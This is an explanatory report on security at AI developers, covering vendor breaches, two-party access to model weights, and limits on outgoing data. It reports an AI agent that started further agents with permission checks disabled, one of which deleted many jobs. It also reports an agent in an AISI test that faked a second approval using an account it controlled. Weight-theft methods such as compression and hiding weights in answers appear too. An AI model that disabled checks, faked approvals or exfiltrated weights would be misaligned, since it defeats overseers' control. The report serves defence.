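### Mixpanel and the data a vendor holds

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used the site where software developers manage their API accounts. In November 2025, after a text-message phishing campaign against Mixpanel, an intruder exported some of its customers' data. The data from OpenAI included the names, email addresses, rough locations and account identifiers of some API users. OpenAI said the data contained no conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details.

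The intruder never accessed OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI's monitoring had nothing to detect. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November, and OpenAI received a copy of the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI then warned users to expect phishing and stopped using Mixpanel.

This theft would have been nearly worthless if OpenAI had sent less data. An analytics company needs to tell users apart to count how many people click a button, but it doesn't need their names or email addresses. OpenAI could have sent random identifiers and kept the list linking them to people to itself. This takes some engineering time and makes it harder for staff to look up an individual user in the analytics tool.

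### Salesloft Drift and the tokens an application holds

Companies often connect an outside application to their own systems so that it can read or add data automatically. The usual method, a standard called OAuth, works like this:

1. An employee clicks "connect" in the application, which sends the browser to a service the company uses, such as Salesforce.
2. The employee logs in there, with a hardware key if the company requires one, and approves a list of permissions.
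3. The service gives the application an access token, and often a refresh token for obtaining new ones.
4. The application uses these tokens from its maker's servers, with no employee present.

The hardware key protects only step 2. Someone who steals the tokens from the application's maker can use them without logging in, and a refresh token may work until somebody cancels it.

Drift is a chat assistant for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce. Salesloft says intruders had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that gave Drift access to customers' Salesforce data. Between 8 and 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce. They searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would let them into other systems. Google's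 investigators estimated that more than 700 organisations were affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Cloudflare was one of the victims, even though its hardware keys had protected it from the 2022 phishing campaign. The intruders copied the text of its customer-support cases. Cloudflare later found 104 of its API tokens in that text and replaced them all.

The intruders also targeted Okta but couldn't use its token, because Okta had limited the network addresses from which Salesforce would accept it. This is unusually direct evidence that the control works, since the same thieves tried the same method on customers with and without it. An intruder working from inside Drift's servers might still have got through, because those servers' addresses were presumably on the approved list.

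### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

AI developers use outside workers to label data, rate answers and test models for harmful behaviour. These workers need access to a model, sometimes before its release.

In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic about misuse of vendor access to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which covers Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a software flaw to obtain an API key, which they used to run models that were not part of their assigned work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the access ran through the vendor environment, which is separate from the interface Anthropic's customers use.

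One of the models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release. The security gap stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not take model weights, reach customer data or break into the company's core networks.

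Press reports from April describe the method differently. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the members belonged to an online forum and combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up. The Next Web reported that they used their knowledge of Anthropic's naming habits to guess the model's web address. The group gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, and a source said the group had not used the model for hacking.

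The two accounts probably describe the same incident, since both give the same month, the same model and access through a vendor. They would also be consistent with each other if the stolen key worked for any model whose address the user knew. In that case, Anthropic could have stopped the contractors by limiting which models each key could call. Keeping an address secret is a poor substitute, because anyone who learns or guesses it can get in.

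Anthropic learned of the breach from an outsider and then responded quickly. An alert whenever a vendor's key is used to call a model outside the vendor's assigned work could have cut the two-week delay to minutes.

The contractors could only send questions to Mythos Preview and read its answers, and they lost that ability when Anthropic closed the route.

Anthropic had also applied weaker controls to contractors in general. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapon filters did not block anything on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off the record of flagged conversations. Anthropic left vetting to the vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less capable people seeking such weapons. A later review of stored conversations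 found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment had not considered these platforms, so this was partly a failure to list every system that needed protection.

### Compromised packages

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that often depend on other packages. A malicious package runs with the permissions of the program or person that installs it, so it can read any keys those permissions allow, without attacking the company's login page or firewall. Shai-Hulud 2 read keys this way on thousands of machines.

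A software package may also have contributed to the Mythos Preview incident. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the incident back through Mercor to LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. Attackers had published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026. A package Anthropic didn't install could therefore have affected it through a breach at another company.

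### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026, the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software. Cathedral has a military focus and was founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. The agents got in within 12 hours, according to a draft of Cathedral's report described in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). The agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

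Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of sales, human-resources and IT systems. These systems held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights.

The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into its software directly. If so, the business software, which took 12 hours to breach, was easier to attack than Anthropic's own. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

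An Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement that the company's monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off access the same day (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It is unclear from the statement whether "the same day" means the day of the alert or the day of the report, which matters because Cathedral's agents needed only half a day.

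The two lists of what Cathedral reached conflict less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Human-resources systems typically hold salaries and job offers, and Cathedral could have found a path to Slack messages without reading many of them. Neither company's account suggests that the business systems led to the weights, so the separation between them seems to have held. But an intruder with more time could have searched the messages for keys.

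### Limiting what a vendor can expose

A company should give each outside application only the permissions it needs. A website chat assistant may need to create a record of a new enquiry, but it rarely needs to read years of support cases. The company should also restrict each token to the vendor's network addresses, as Okta did, and set it to expire. A refresh token can outlast that limit, so the company should regularly review its connections and cancel unused ones. If a service offers only broad permissions, the company must accept the risk or do without the connection.

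Contractors should log in through the customer's own SSO service. The customer can then require a hardware key, see each person's activity and close the account on the day the work ends. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends MFA and the removal of inactive accounts. But SSO would not have stopped the Drift thieves, who did not need to log in. It might not have stopped the Mythos Preview contractors either, because they took a key from a platform they were already using.

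A separate environment would have worked better in that case. Contractors could work in a browser-based workspace that connects only to the models and data for their task. The AI developer could keep the API key in a gateway it runs, so that the key never reaches the workspace. A flaw in the labelling platform would then expose only that task. The developer would have to build and maintain the gateway, and the workspace may be slow or lack tools that contractors are used to.

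The most useful habit for packages is pinning, which means recording the exact version of every package, including indirect ones, along with a digital fingerprint of its contents. The build system rejects anything that doesn't match, so a malicious new release doesn't get in automatically. A company can also wait a week before adopting new releases, by which time somebody else may have found any malware. The malicious LiteLLM releases, for example, were available for only hours.

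A developer that delays every update by a week will miss a 48-hour deadline for patching a flaw that criminals are already using, so engineers need a quick way to approve urgent security fixes after a second person has reviewed the change. Pinning a package to one version doesn't help if that version was already malicious, so companies should install packages in a sandbox without valuable keys.

Contracts mostly help after a breach. They can require the vendor to report an intrusion within, say, 48 hours, share its logs, delete old data and obtain consent before passing data to subcontractors. Prompt notice lets a customer cancel tokens and warn its users sooner. However, a small vendor may be unable to pay for the damage even if it accepts liability.

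### What questionnaires and certificates prove

RAND's SL2 benchmark requires a security review of every new vendor. In practice, this often means a questionnaire and a certificate. A common certificate is SOC 2, an audit report on whether a company's security controls match its own description of them. The auditor examines a defined part of the business and usually tests samples, so a clean report can be accurate and still not cover the system that later leaks.

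There is little evidence that these reviews prevent breaches. A convincing study would compare breach rates at similar vendors with and without a certificate, or at customers that do and don't screen their vendors. Verizon's third-party share doesn't separate reviewed vendors from others, so it can't be used to tell whether reviews work. Even if certified vendors had a lower breach rate, the reason could be that careful companies are more likely to seek certificates.

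Tom's Hardware reports an allegation that fake security credentials from Delve, a compliance start-up, led to the LiteLLM breach. Fake credentials could have hidden weak security from customers who relied on them, but they would not have given the attackers access. The allegation is a reason to check who carried out an audit.

A weak questionnaire does little to help a customer avoid vendors with poor security, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 of 200 possible vendors have poor security. The questionnaire passes 90% of the good vendors and 70% of the poor ones, since a poor vendor can also tick "yes". The customer is left with 144 good vendors and 28 poor ones, so the share with poor security falls only from 20% to 16%. The customer has also turned away 16 good vendors.

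Specific questions are more useful, especially if the customer can check the answers. A reviewer might ask the vendor to show how it stores customers' tokens, which employees can read them and how quickly it can cancel them all. The customer can test some controls itself, for example by trying to use a token from an unapproved address.

Customers can use questionnaires to find out what data a vendor wants and which subcontractors will receive it, and to identify obviously careless vendors they should refuse. But questionnaires are a poor basis for giving any vendor broad access.

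### Why reviews fall behind, and what they cost

A fast-growing company gets more requests for new tools as it adds teams, but usually hires reviewers only after a backlog appears. Each approved vendor needs another review when it adds a feature, changes subcontractors or asks for more access. Employees can also bypass the purchasing process by connecting a free application in a few clicks.

Suppose an AI developer grows steadily from 1,000 to 2,000 employees in a year, and every 100 employees request 15 new tools annually. With an average of 1,500 employees, it receives 225 requests. A full review takes 20 hours, so two reviewers working 1,600 hours each can complete 160. The other 65 requests either wait or go through without a full review. If the company doubles again the next year, it will receive 450 requests and need six reviewers, not counting repeat reviews.

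| Review policy | Hours in the first year | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of all 225 vendors | 4,500 | $450,000 |
| Full review of 45 vendors with sensitive access, two hours for each of the rest | 1,260 | $126,000 |

The cheaper policy needs less than one full-time reviewer. It depends on sorting requests correctly, and a company can overlook an important category, as Anthropic did when it omitted its human feedback platforms. The two-hour check should therefore establish what data the vendor receives, whether it gets a token and which systems it can reach. A later request for more access should trigger a full review.

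Delaying a tool can cost more than reviewing it. If a tool would save each member of a ten-person team an hour a week, a four-week wait costs $4,000 in staff time, twice the price of a full review. Refusing tools has a similar cost, and employees may respond by putting company data into personal accounts that the company doesn't control. Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by keeping a list of approved tools and answering low-risk requests within a day or two.

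Requiring SSO also costs money, because many vendors include it only in their more expensive plans. The company can recover part of this cost by cancelling tools that duplicate one another, which also reduces the number of vendors to review.

A developer with a long backlog should first stop employees from connecting new applications without an administrator's approval. It can then list the tokens that already give outside applications access to its code, chat, email and cloud accounts. Cancelling the unused ones takes minutes and doesn't remove any tool that employees still need.

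## Restricting access to the weights

The outsiders who got into Anthropic's systems through vendors did not reach the model weights, but an intruder who takes over the account of an employee who can read them might. The risk depends on how many copies of the weights exist and how many people and programs can read them.

Few real cases show how well access restrictions work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict RAND's count of one or two leaked models, because weights can also leak without a break-in. The support for these controls therefore comes from expert judgement, developers' own descriptions and some arithmetic.

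### Where the copies accumulate

A company can't benefit from its weights if it locks them away. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that customers' requests have to reach servers that hold the weights, and that researchers need the weights on research machines to train new models.

The first copies appear during training. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. Researchers load checkpoints to test them or to train new versions from them. When the company releases a model, it copies the weights to every group of servers that runs the model for customers.

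| Stage | Copies that accumulate | Who or what may be able to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Checkpoints from throughout the run | The training job, the engineers who run it, cluster administrators |
| Research | Retrained versions and copies on experimental servers | Researchers, their jobs, anyone who shares their storage |
| Internal use | Models that produce training data or score other models' answers | The program that runs the model and its engineers |
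| Customer service | Copies in each data centre or partner's cloud | The serving program, its operators, some of the partner's administrators |

In February 2026, Anthropic listed the kinds of models it was running. Its main commercial models ran on its own service and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Versions for national-security customers ran in two classified Amazon clouds. The list also included older models, versions that Anthropic or its customers had retrained, and models for internal use only. Each model needs at least one copy of its weights, and popular models need many.

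A checkpoint from the last days of training is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. It may be worth more to a thief who wants answers to dangerous questions, because developers usually wait until late in training to teach models to refuse them. RAND warns that one poorly protected copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. The cheapest remedy is to delete checkpoints that nobody will use again.

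### Storage, encryption and logs

Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, a company keeps weights on servers with built-in access control and encryption, never on laptops. Researchers may copy them to another server that meets the same rules. The company must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. Because a search for exact duplicates would miss a compressed or retrained version, the company should also look for very large unregistered files.

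SL2 requires 256-bit encryption and a key management system that releases keys only after a login. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk or leaves a storage folder open to the internet. It does little against an intruder who has hijacked an authorised account, because the system will decrypt the files for that account. The chips that run the model also need the weights in readable form, unless the hardware can keep them encrypted during use, which RAND doesn't require until SL4.

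The login rules cover the weight files, any code that can read the weights, and any settings that affect their security. Staff must connect through the internal network or a VPN and use a hardware key. RAND wants a new key check for every interaction, or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. Taken literally, that could mean touching the key 60 times an hour. Anthropic makes users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which is much less disruptive but gives malware on an employee's laptop more time to use the session.

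Each of these interactions goes into a log that staff can add to but not edit. To be useful in an investigation, each entry should identify the person or program, the copy of the weights, the time and the amount of data read.

Logs also have to cover AI agents, as an incident at Anthropic shows. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, so it might not have noticed if an agent had copied a file instead. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

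SL2 does not cap the number of people who can access the weights. The whole relevant development team can have access, which could mean hundreds of people at a large developer.

### Using a model without being able to copy it

SL3 is much stricter. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, and researchers can't make further copies. The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys don't run anything with weaker security, and the company doesn't share those machines with other organisations, as cloud customers often do.

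SL3 also stops authorised users from reading the weight files directly. They have to work through a copy-resistant interface, which lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to extract. RAND suggests three designs.

The most restrictive design allows access to the model only through functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers can only send and receive text. Researchers who retrain the model get two more functions. One runs the model on their input and returns the results from its final layer. The other works backwards through the model to calculate gradients, the numbers used to adjust it.

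These functions need careful review because even one that returns a single weight can leak the whole model if a program calls it once for every weight. RAND warns that engineers could also extract the weights if they can choose any formula for scoring the model's errors and see the score. They could write a formula whose result reveals a weight.

Another design lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much data they can take out. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, for up to 50 accounts. It also suggests limiting total annual output to, for example, 1% of the size of the weights. These limits are inconsistent for a model of 1 TB (1,000 GB), the size RAND uses as an example. The annual limit would be 10 GB, but a single researcher's quota adds up to 12 GB a year, and all 50 quotas to 600 GB.

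A thief may not need the full terabyte, because a version with only 4 bits per weight still works fairly well. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the smaller copy is 250 GB. At 1 GB a month, one hijacked account would need almost 21 years to extract it, while 50 accounts would need five months. RAND recommends a larger safety margin and assumes the weights are at least ten times smaller than the file. At a tenth of the size, one account would need about eight years and 50 accounts two months. The quota is a strong defence against one hijacked account, but a weak one against an intruder who controls many accounts or can raise the quota. Companies can also limit the data leaving a whole network.

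For work that needs unrestricted access to the weights, RAND suggests an isolated computer in a room where nobody can carry electronic devices in or out. An engineer can run anything there, but can take away only what they remember or write on paper. This setup is expensive and hard to provide for a large research team.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes access to unreleased weights through a monitored interface with a rate limit, but gives no figure for the limit.

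### Who gets access and who approves it

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated computer and 20 to make copies of the weights. Nobody keeps access permanently. These caps were among the most disputed parts of the study. Some experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. Copy-resistant interfaces reduce the conflict because researchers who can work through them don't need direct access.

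Those few still need someone else's approval. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company's two-party system works:

1. An employee requests access to the weights and logs in with a hardware key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves it at the time.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

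OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar service called AccessManager, which uses written policies to determine who can approve access to each resource. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions so that employees would not request broad ones out of convenience, but people still made the final decision.

RAND sets stricter requirements for copying the full weights, for example to open a new data centre. Several people, including a key executive such as the head of information security, must approve the copying each time, and each approval covers a fixed number of copies.

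### How much a smaller group helps

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of taking over any given account that can read the weights. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the takeovers are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* accounts falls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *p* is the yearly chance for each account. If access also needs a second account's approval, the attacker has to take over at least two. The chance of that happening within the year is

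1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The last term removes the cases in which the attacker takes over exactly one account. The attacker must also control both accounts at the same time. The bottom row of the table assumes that each takeover lasts 14 days, the median time to detection in Mandiant's data.

| What the attacker achieves in a year | 500 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over at least one account | 99.996% | 33% |
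| Takes over at least two accounts | 99.95% | 6% |
| Controls two accounts at the same time | Roughly 90% | 0.6% |

Two-party approval adds little protection if any two of 500 people can approve each other's requests. It works much better in a small group, so a company should cut the number of accounts with access before relying on it. The company can also limit who approves each person's requests. If each employee's requests go to one of two named colleagues, an intruder with two random accounts probably can't use either one to approve the other's requests.

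Real account takeovers are correlated. Suppose the 20 employees share ten workstations, two to each, and malware has a 2% chance of infecting each workstation, which would give the attacker both accounts. Each account still has a 2% chance of being taken over, but the chance that the attacker gets at least two rises from 6% to 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

A shared administrator creates a similar problem. If one administrator can reset all 20 logins, an attacker who takes over that account doesn't need to steal any of the logins separately. If the chance of such a takeover is 2%, the total risk rises from 6% to about 8%, and with five such administrators it rises to 15%. Phishing campaigns also hit many employees at once, as the one against Cloudflare did in 2022.

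The example also leaves out programs that can read the weights. If 20 employees and 200 automated jobs have access, the company has to protect all 220.

### Ways around the second approval

The most common weakness is probably that people who approve dozens of legitimate requests a week eventually stop reading them. Requests should name a specific task and copy of the weights, and go to someone who knows the project. The security team can send occasional test requests with a bad justification and count how many are approved. Good interfaces also help by reducing the number of requests to review.

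Employees may get around two-party approval by colluding or by deceiving a colleague who trusts them. Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models, ASL-3, excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers, and this group includes anyone who can request access to systems that process the weights. Two-party approval is therefore mainly a defence against an outsider with one stolen account.

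Emergency accounts deliberately bypass approval. If a training run crashes at night while the approver is asleep, idle hardware can quickly cost more than an engineer's time. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $20,000 an hour. To avoid needing an emergency account, a company can keep two approvers on call. If it still needs one, it can split the login between two people, alert the security team at every use, and replace the credentials afterwards. OpenAI said in 2024 that exceptions backed by other safeguards were sometimes vital. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses as work still to do.

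Automated jobs need weights at all hours, so a person can't approve each read. The risk then comes from anyone who can edit the job. An intruder who adds one line to a training program may be able to make it copy the weights elsewhere without requesting access. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code. The company should also let each job read only the model it needs and write only to approved storage.

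Administrators may be able to change the approval rule or bypass it by opening the files directly. RAND warns about "force submit" features, which let someone submit a code change without review. Any change to the rule should need the same two approvals as access to the weights. The company can also have one team manage the encrypted files and another manage the keys, so that neither can read the weights alone.

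The two approvals also have to come from different people. In a 2026 AISI test described by ai.rud.is, an AI agent used a second account it controlled to make a change to an outside software project look approved. A company can prevent this by accepting approvals only from named employees with their own hardware keys, and by requiring two people to add an approver.

### What it costs researchers

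RAND acknowledges that its SL3 rules forbid popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), because these tools need full access to the weights. Researchers would have to rebuild them or use the isolated computer.

An output quota also limits what researchers can study. Recording 10,000 internal values for each of a million words, at two bytes per value, would produce 20 GB of data, which would take 20 months to export under a quota of 1 GB a month. Researchers would have to analyse the data on the secure server and export only a summary. That works if they know what to look for, but it slows debugging when the cause of a problem is unclear and the next step depends on browsing the raw data.

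The cost of waiting for approval is easier to estimate. In another invented example, 50 researchers each make four requests a week, and each request takes 20 minutes of the researcher's time and five of the approver's. At $100 an hour, that costs $400,000 over 48 working weeks. If a new interface makes 90% of the requests unnecessary, the annual cost falls to $40,000, and the saving can pay for much of the interface's development. The SL3 benchmark also requires a security review before any sensitive action, which RAND warns may cause significant delays.

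Developers have described the effect on research but haven't reported how much delay weight approvals cause. Anthropic said in 2025 that extra review of sensitive code had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helped with routine changes. That claim covers changes to code, not requests to read the weights.

OpenAI had a harder time in 2026, when it tightened security on its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, engineers still had to move a significant number of other workloads to more secure systems.

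Much of that work involved isolating AI agents from the internet and monitoring their behaviour, so the delays don't measure how much restricting access to weights would slow research. But OpenAI also removed shared services and reduced permanent access rights, which SL3 would require too. It had to make these changes while experiments depended on the old arrangements. A developer that builds its research tools around a copy-resistant interface from the start should have less to rebuild.

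## Limits on data leaving the network

An intruder who can read the weights still has to move them to a computer outside the company. An egress limit can block that transfer or stretch it from hours to weeks. The extra time helps only if somebody notices the transfer and stops it.

### Lists of permitted destinations

A company can block every outgoing connection except those to destinations on a list, a rule engineers call "deny by default". A server that runs a model for customers may need to reach only the gateway that relays their requests, a log server and an internal store of approved software. The rule would then block an intruder who tries to send a file from that server to a rented machine outside the network.

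The company should enforce the list outside the server as well as in the server's own firewall, because an intruder with administrator rights can switch that firewall off. The outside controls should sit both in the network that links the cluster's machines and at the boundary with the internet. Each refused connection from a server that holds weights should raise an alarm. Such a server contacts the same few machines every day, so a refusal usually means a broken program or an intruder. The same alarm on employees' laptops would go off constantly, because people visit new sites all day.

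The list of permitted destinations has to be precise. If it includes a whole cloud storage service, an intruder can open an account there and send the weights to it, so the entry should name the company's own account. Permitted services need their own lists too, because an internal software store that downloads packages from the internet can become a way out for every machine that can reach it.

OpenAI described its research infrastructure in 2024, and Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* lists a deny-by-default egress policy among the features. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times story from July 2025, describes a "deny-by-default" approach to internet connections and says OpenAI had physically separated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks. The 2025 change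 may have extended the existing rule to more systems. OpenAI also cautioned in 2024 that "airgap", the usual word for complete separation, is too vague for AI services, which need some outside connections.

### Rate caps and the time they buy

A rate cap restricts how fast data can leave, whatever the destination. A company can set it on each server, on the network switches or at the cable that leaves the building. The time a thief needs is

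time = size / rate

Two terabytes of weights contain 16 trillion bits. Sending them out of the network takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Rate | Full copy, 2 TB | Copy a tenth of the size, 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
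| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |

A thief who can shrink the file tenfold cancels the benefit of a cap ten times tighter.

An alarm based on how much data a server sends each day works better than one that triggers only when traffic hits the cap. A thief can avoid the second kind by staying just below the cap, and 9 megabits per second still moves 97 GB a day. If a server normally sends 20 GB a day and the daily alarm triggers at 40 GB, a thief can add at most 20 GB a day without triggering it. At that rate, the full copy takes 100 days and the smaller one takes ten.

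### How far the file can shrink

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 "with minimal trade-offs", cutting the time a theft takes from months to days. They tested this on two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The table gives the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Its figures are based on an assumed 16 bits per weight in the original files.

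| Model | Reduction in size | Original score | Score after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | About 8-fold | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | About 14-fold | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| 1.5 billion weights | About 28-fold | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | About 5-fold | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| 7 billion weights | About 7-fold | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| 7 billion weights | About 11-fold | 70.5% | 48.5% |

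The smaller model's results support the lower end of the claim, since it lost only 1.6 points at a 14-fold reduction, which the paper rounds up to 16-fold. The larger model lost 22 points at a milder reduction, which is a serious loss. But the researchers put much less effort into restoring it, so a determined thief might do better.

The upper end has weaker support. It relies on a 160-fold reduction of a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers measured how far the shrunken weights differed from the originals but did not test how well that model still answered questions. By the same measure, larger models seemed easier to shrink, which is worrying because frontier models are much larger than any in the study.

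A developer should therefore plan for at least a tenfold reduction in file size, which RAND already assumed in 2024. A hundredfold reduction is unproven, but it would shorten the 18.5-day transfer to 4.4 hours, the same time the full file takes at 1 gigabit per second.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress, but this made compression only 3–10% harder. If the compressed file grows by the same proportion, the 1.9-day transfer takes at most about four and a half hours longer, so tightening the cap on outgoing data is more worthwhile.

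### Noticing the theft in time

If the company has the same chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, the chance that a transfer lasting *T* days finishes undetected is

(1 − p)ᵀ

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% daily chance of detection (*p*), at which half of all thieves would stay hidden for almost two years. A cap of 10 megabits per second would then hardly matter, because the transfer would take 18.5 days and a thief would have a 98% chance of completing it.

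Mandiant's median of 14 days to detection implies that a thief has about a 4.8% chance of being caught each day. At that rate, the thief's chance of finishing the full copy falls to 40%, but the chance for the copy a tenth of the size is still 91%. Tightening the cap to 1 megabit per second lowers those chances to 0.01% and 40%. These are rough estimates, since Mandiant's figure covers intrusions of all kinds and a company should watch its weight servers more closely than the rest of its network. Still, they show that a cap and good monitoring each make the other more effective.

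The company also has to act on the alarm. In August 2026, OpenAI set out response times for its monitoring of AI models in training. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. In that hour, 450 GB could leave the network at 1 gigabit per second, more than twice the size of the smaller copy, compared with 4.5 GB at 10 megabits per second.

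An automatic block is faster, but a false alarm causes an outage. That risk is reasonable on a storage server that rarely sends anything out. On a server that handles customer requests, the company could slow the traffic automatically and have someone on call decide whether to cut it off.

A watermark, a hidden mark in a model's weights, can help trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues added one that records which data centre a copy came from and when. Adding it took about a tenth of a second on one chip. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

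### Where a cap leaks

Ten exits capped at 10 megabits per second each allow 100 megabits per second in total, enough to move the full copy in under two days. The company therefore has to cap the combined rate, which means finding every exit, including backup links and remote administration tools.

Companies also need to move weights between their own sites. Sending a new 2 TB model to another data centre under the 10-megabit-per-second cap would take 18.5 days, so engineers will want a fast link without a cap. The thief can then copy the weights over that link to a less protected site and send them out from there. The fast link should accept only scheduled transfers between named machines, and the second site needs an equally strict cap on data leaving its network.

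Limiting outbound data is harder for a developer that rents computers from several cloud companies, because each provider has its own network controls and logs, and the developer may not control the physical network connection. Anthropic's main models, for example, run on its own service and three outside cloud platforms. A thief will look for the provider with the loosest cap, and a daily total is meaningful only if it includes traffic from all the providers.

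Customer traffic is the hardest data to limit because the company can't simply block it. Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who controls the servers and hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts the intruder also controls. If there are 200,000 such accounts a day and a tenth of each answer carries stolen data, a 3.6 TB model that produces only text would take about 16 years to leak in full, or about six months after a 32-fold reduction in size. If each account also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and under four days. Few criminal groups could run an operation that large, so this route matters mainly for defence against states. Because images speed up the leak, developers still have a reason to keep image and video generation on separate servers and tightly cap the data leaving the servers that hold the main language model.

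*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes a much stronger version of the cap. An inner data centre holds the weights and sends compressed answers to an outer one, which deals with customers. A slow cable connects the two, and several independent meters count all the data that crosses it. The model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts stay in the inner data centre, so they don't count towards the cap. If all the answers a model ever gives take up less space than its weights, the company can cap the total data sent out below the size of the weights, which makes it impossible to steal all of them over the network.

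Whether that condition holds depends on how heavily customers use the model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and each weight and each token takes two bytes. If the model produces a trillion tokens in its lifetime, its answers total 2 TB, the same size as the weights. A thief who hijacked 1% of that traffic could take only 20 GB, while even the copy a tenth of the size is 200 GB. If the model instead produces a trillion tokens every day, the thief could take that smaller copy in ten days with the same 1%.

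Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that limits on outgoing data could cheaply stop anyone who doesn't physically enter the data centre, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful layer of defence. An intruder could still use the model inside the data centre without taking the weights.

### Hardware caps and software caps

RAND's benchmarks first require "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" at SL4, the level meant to defend against leading state groups. An intruder who takes over a network administrator's account can raise a cap set in software. A software cap is still worth having against mid-tier attackers if the company requires two people to approve any change to it and manages it from accounts that can't read the weights.

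RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about rate limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and said companies could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts may have had different systems in mind. A tight cap can work for a training cluster that sends out little more than logs, but not for a service that sends images and video to millions of people.

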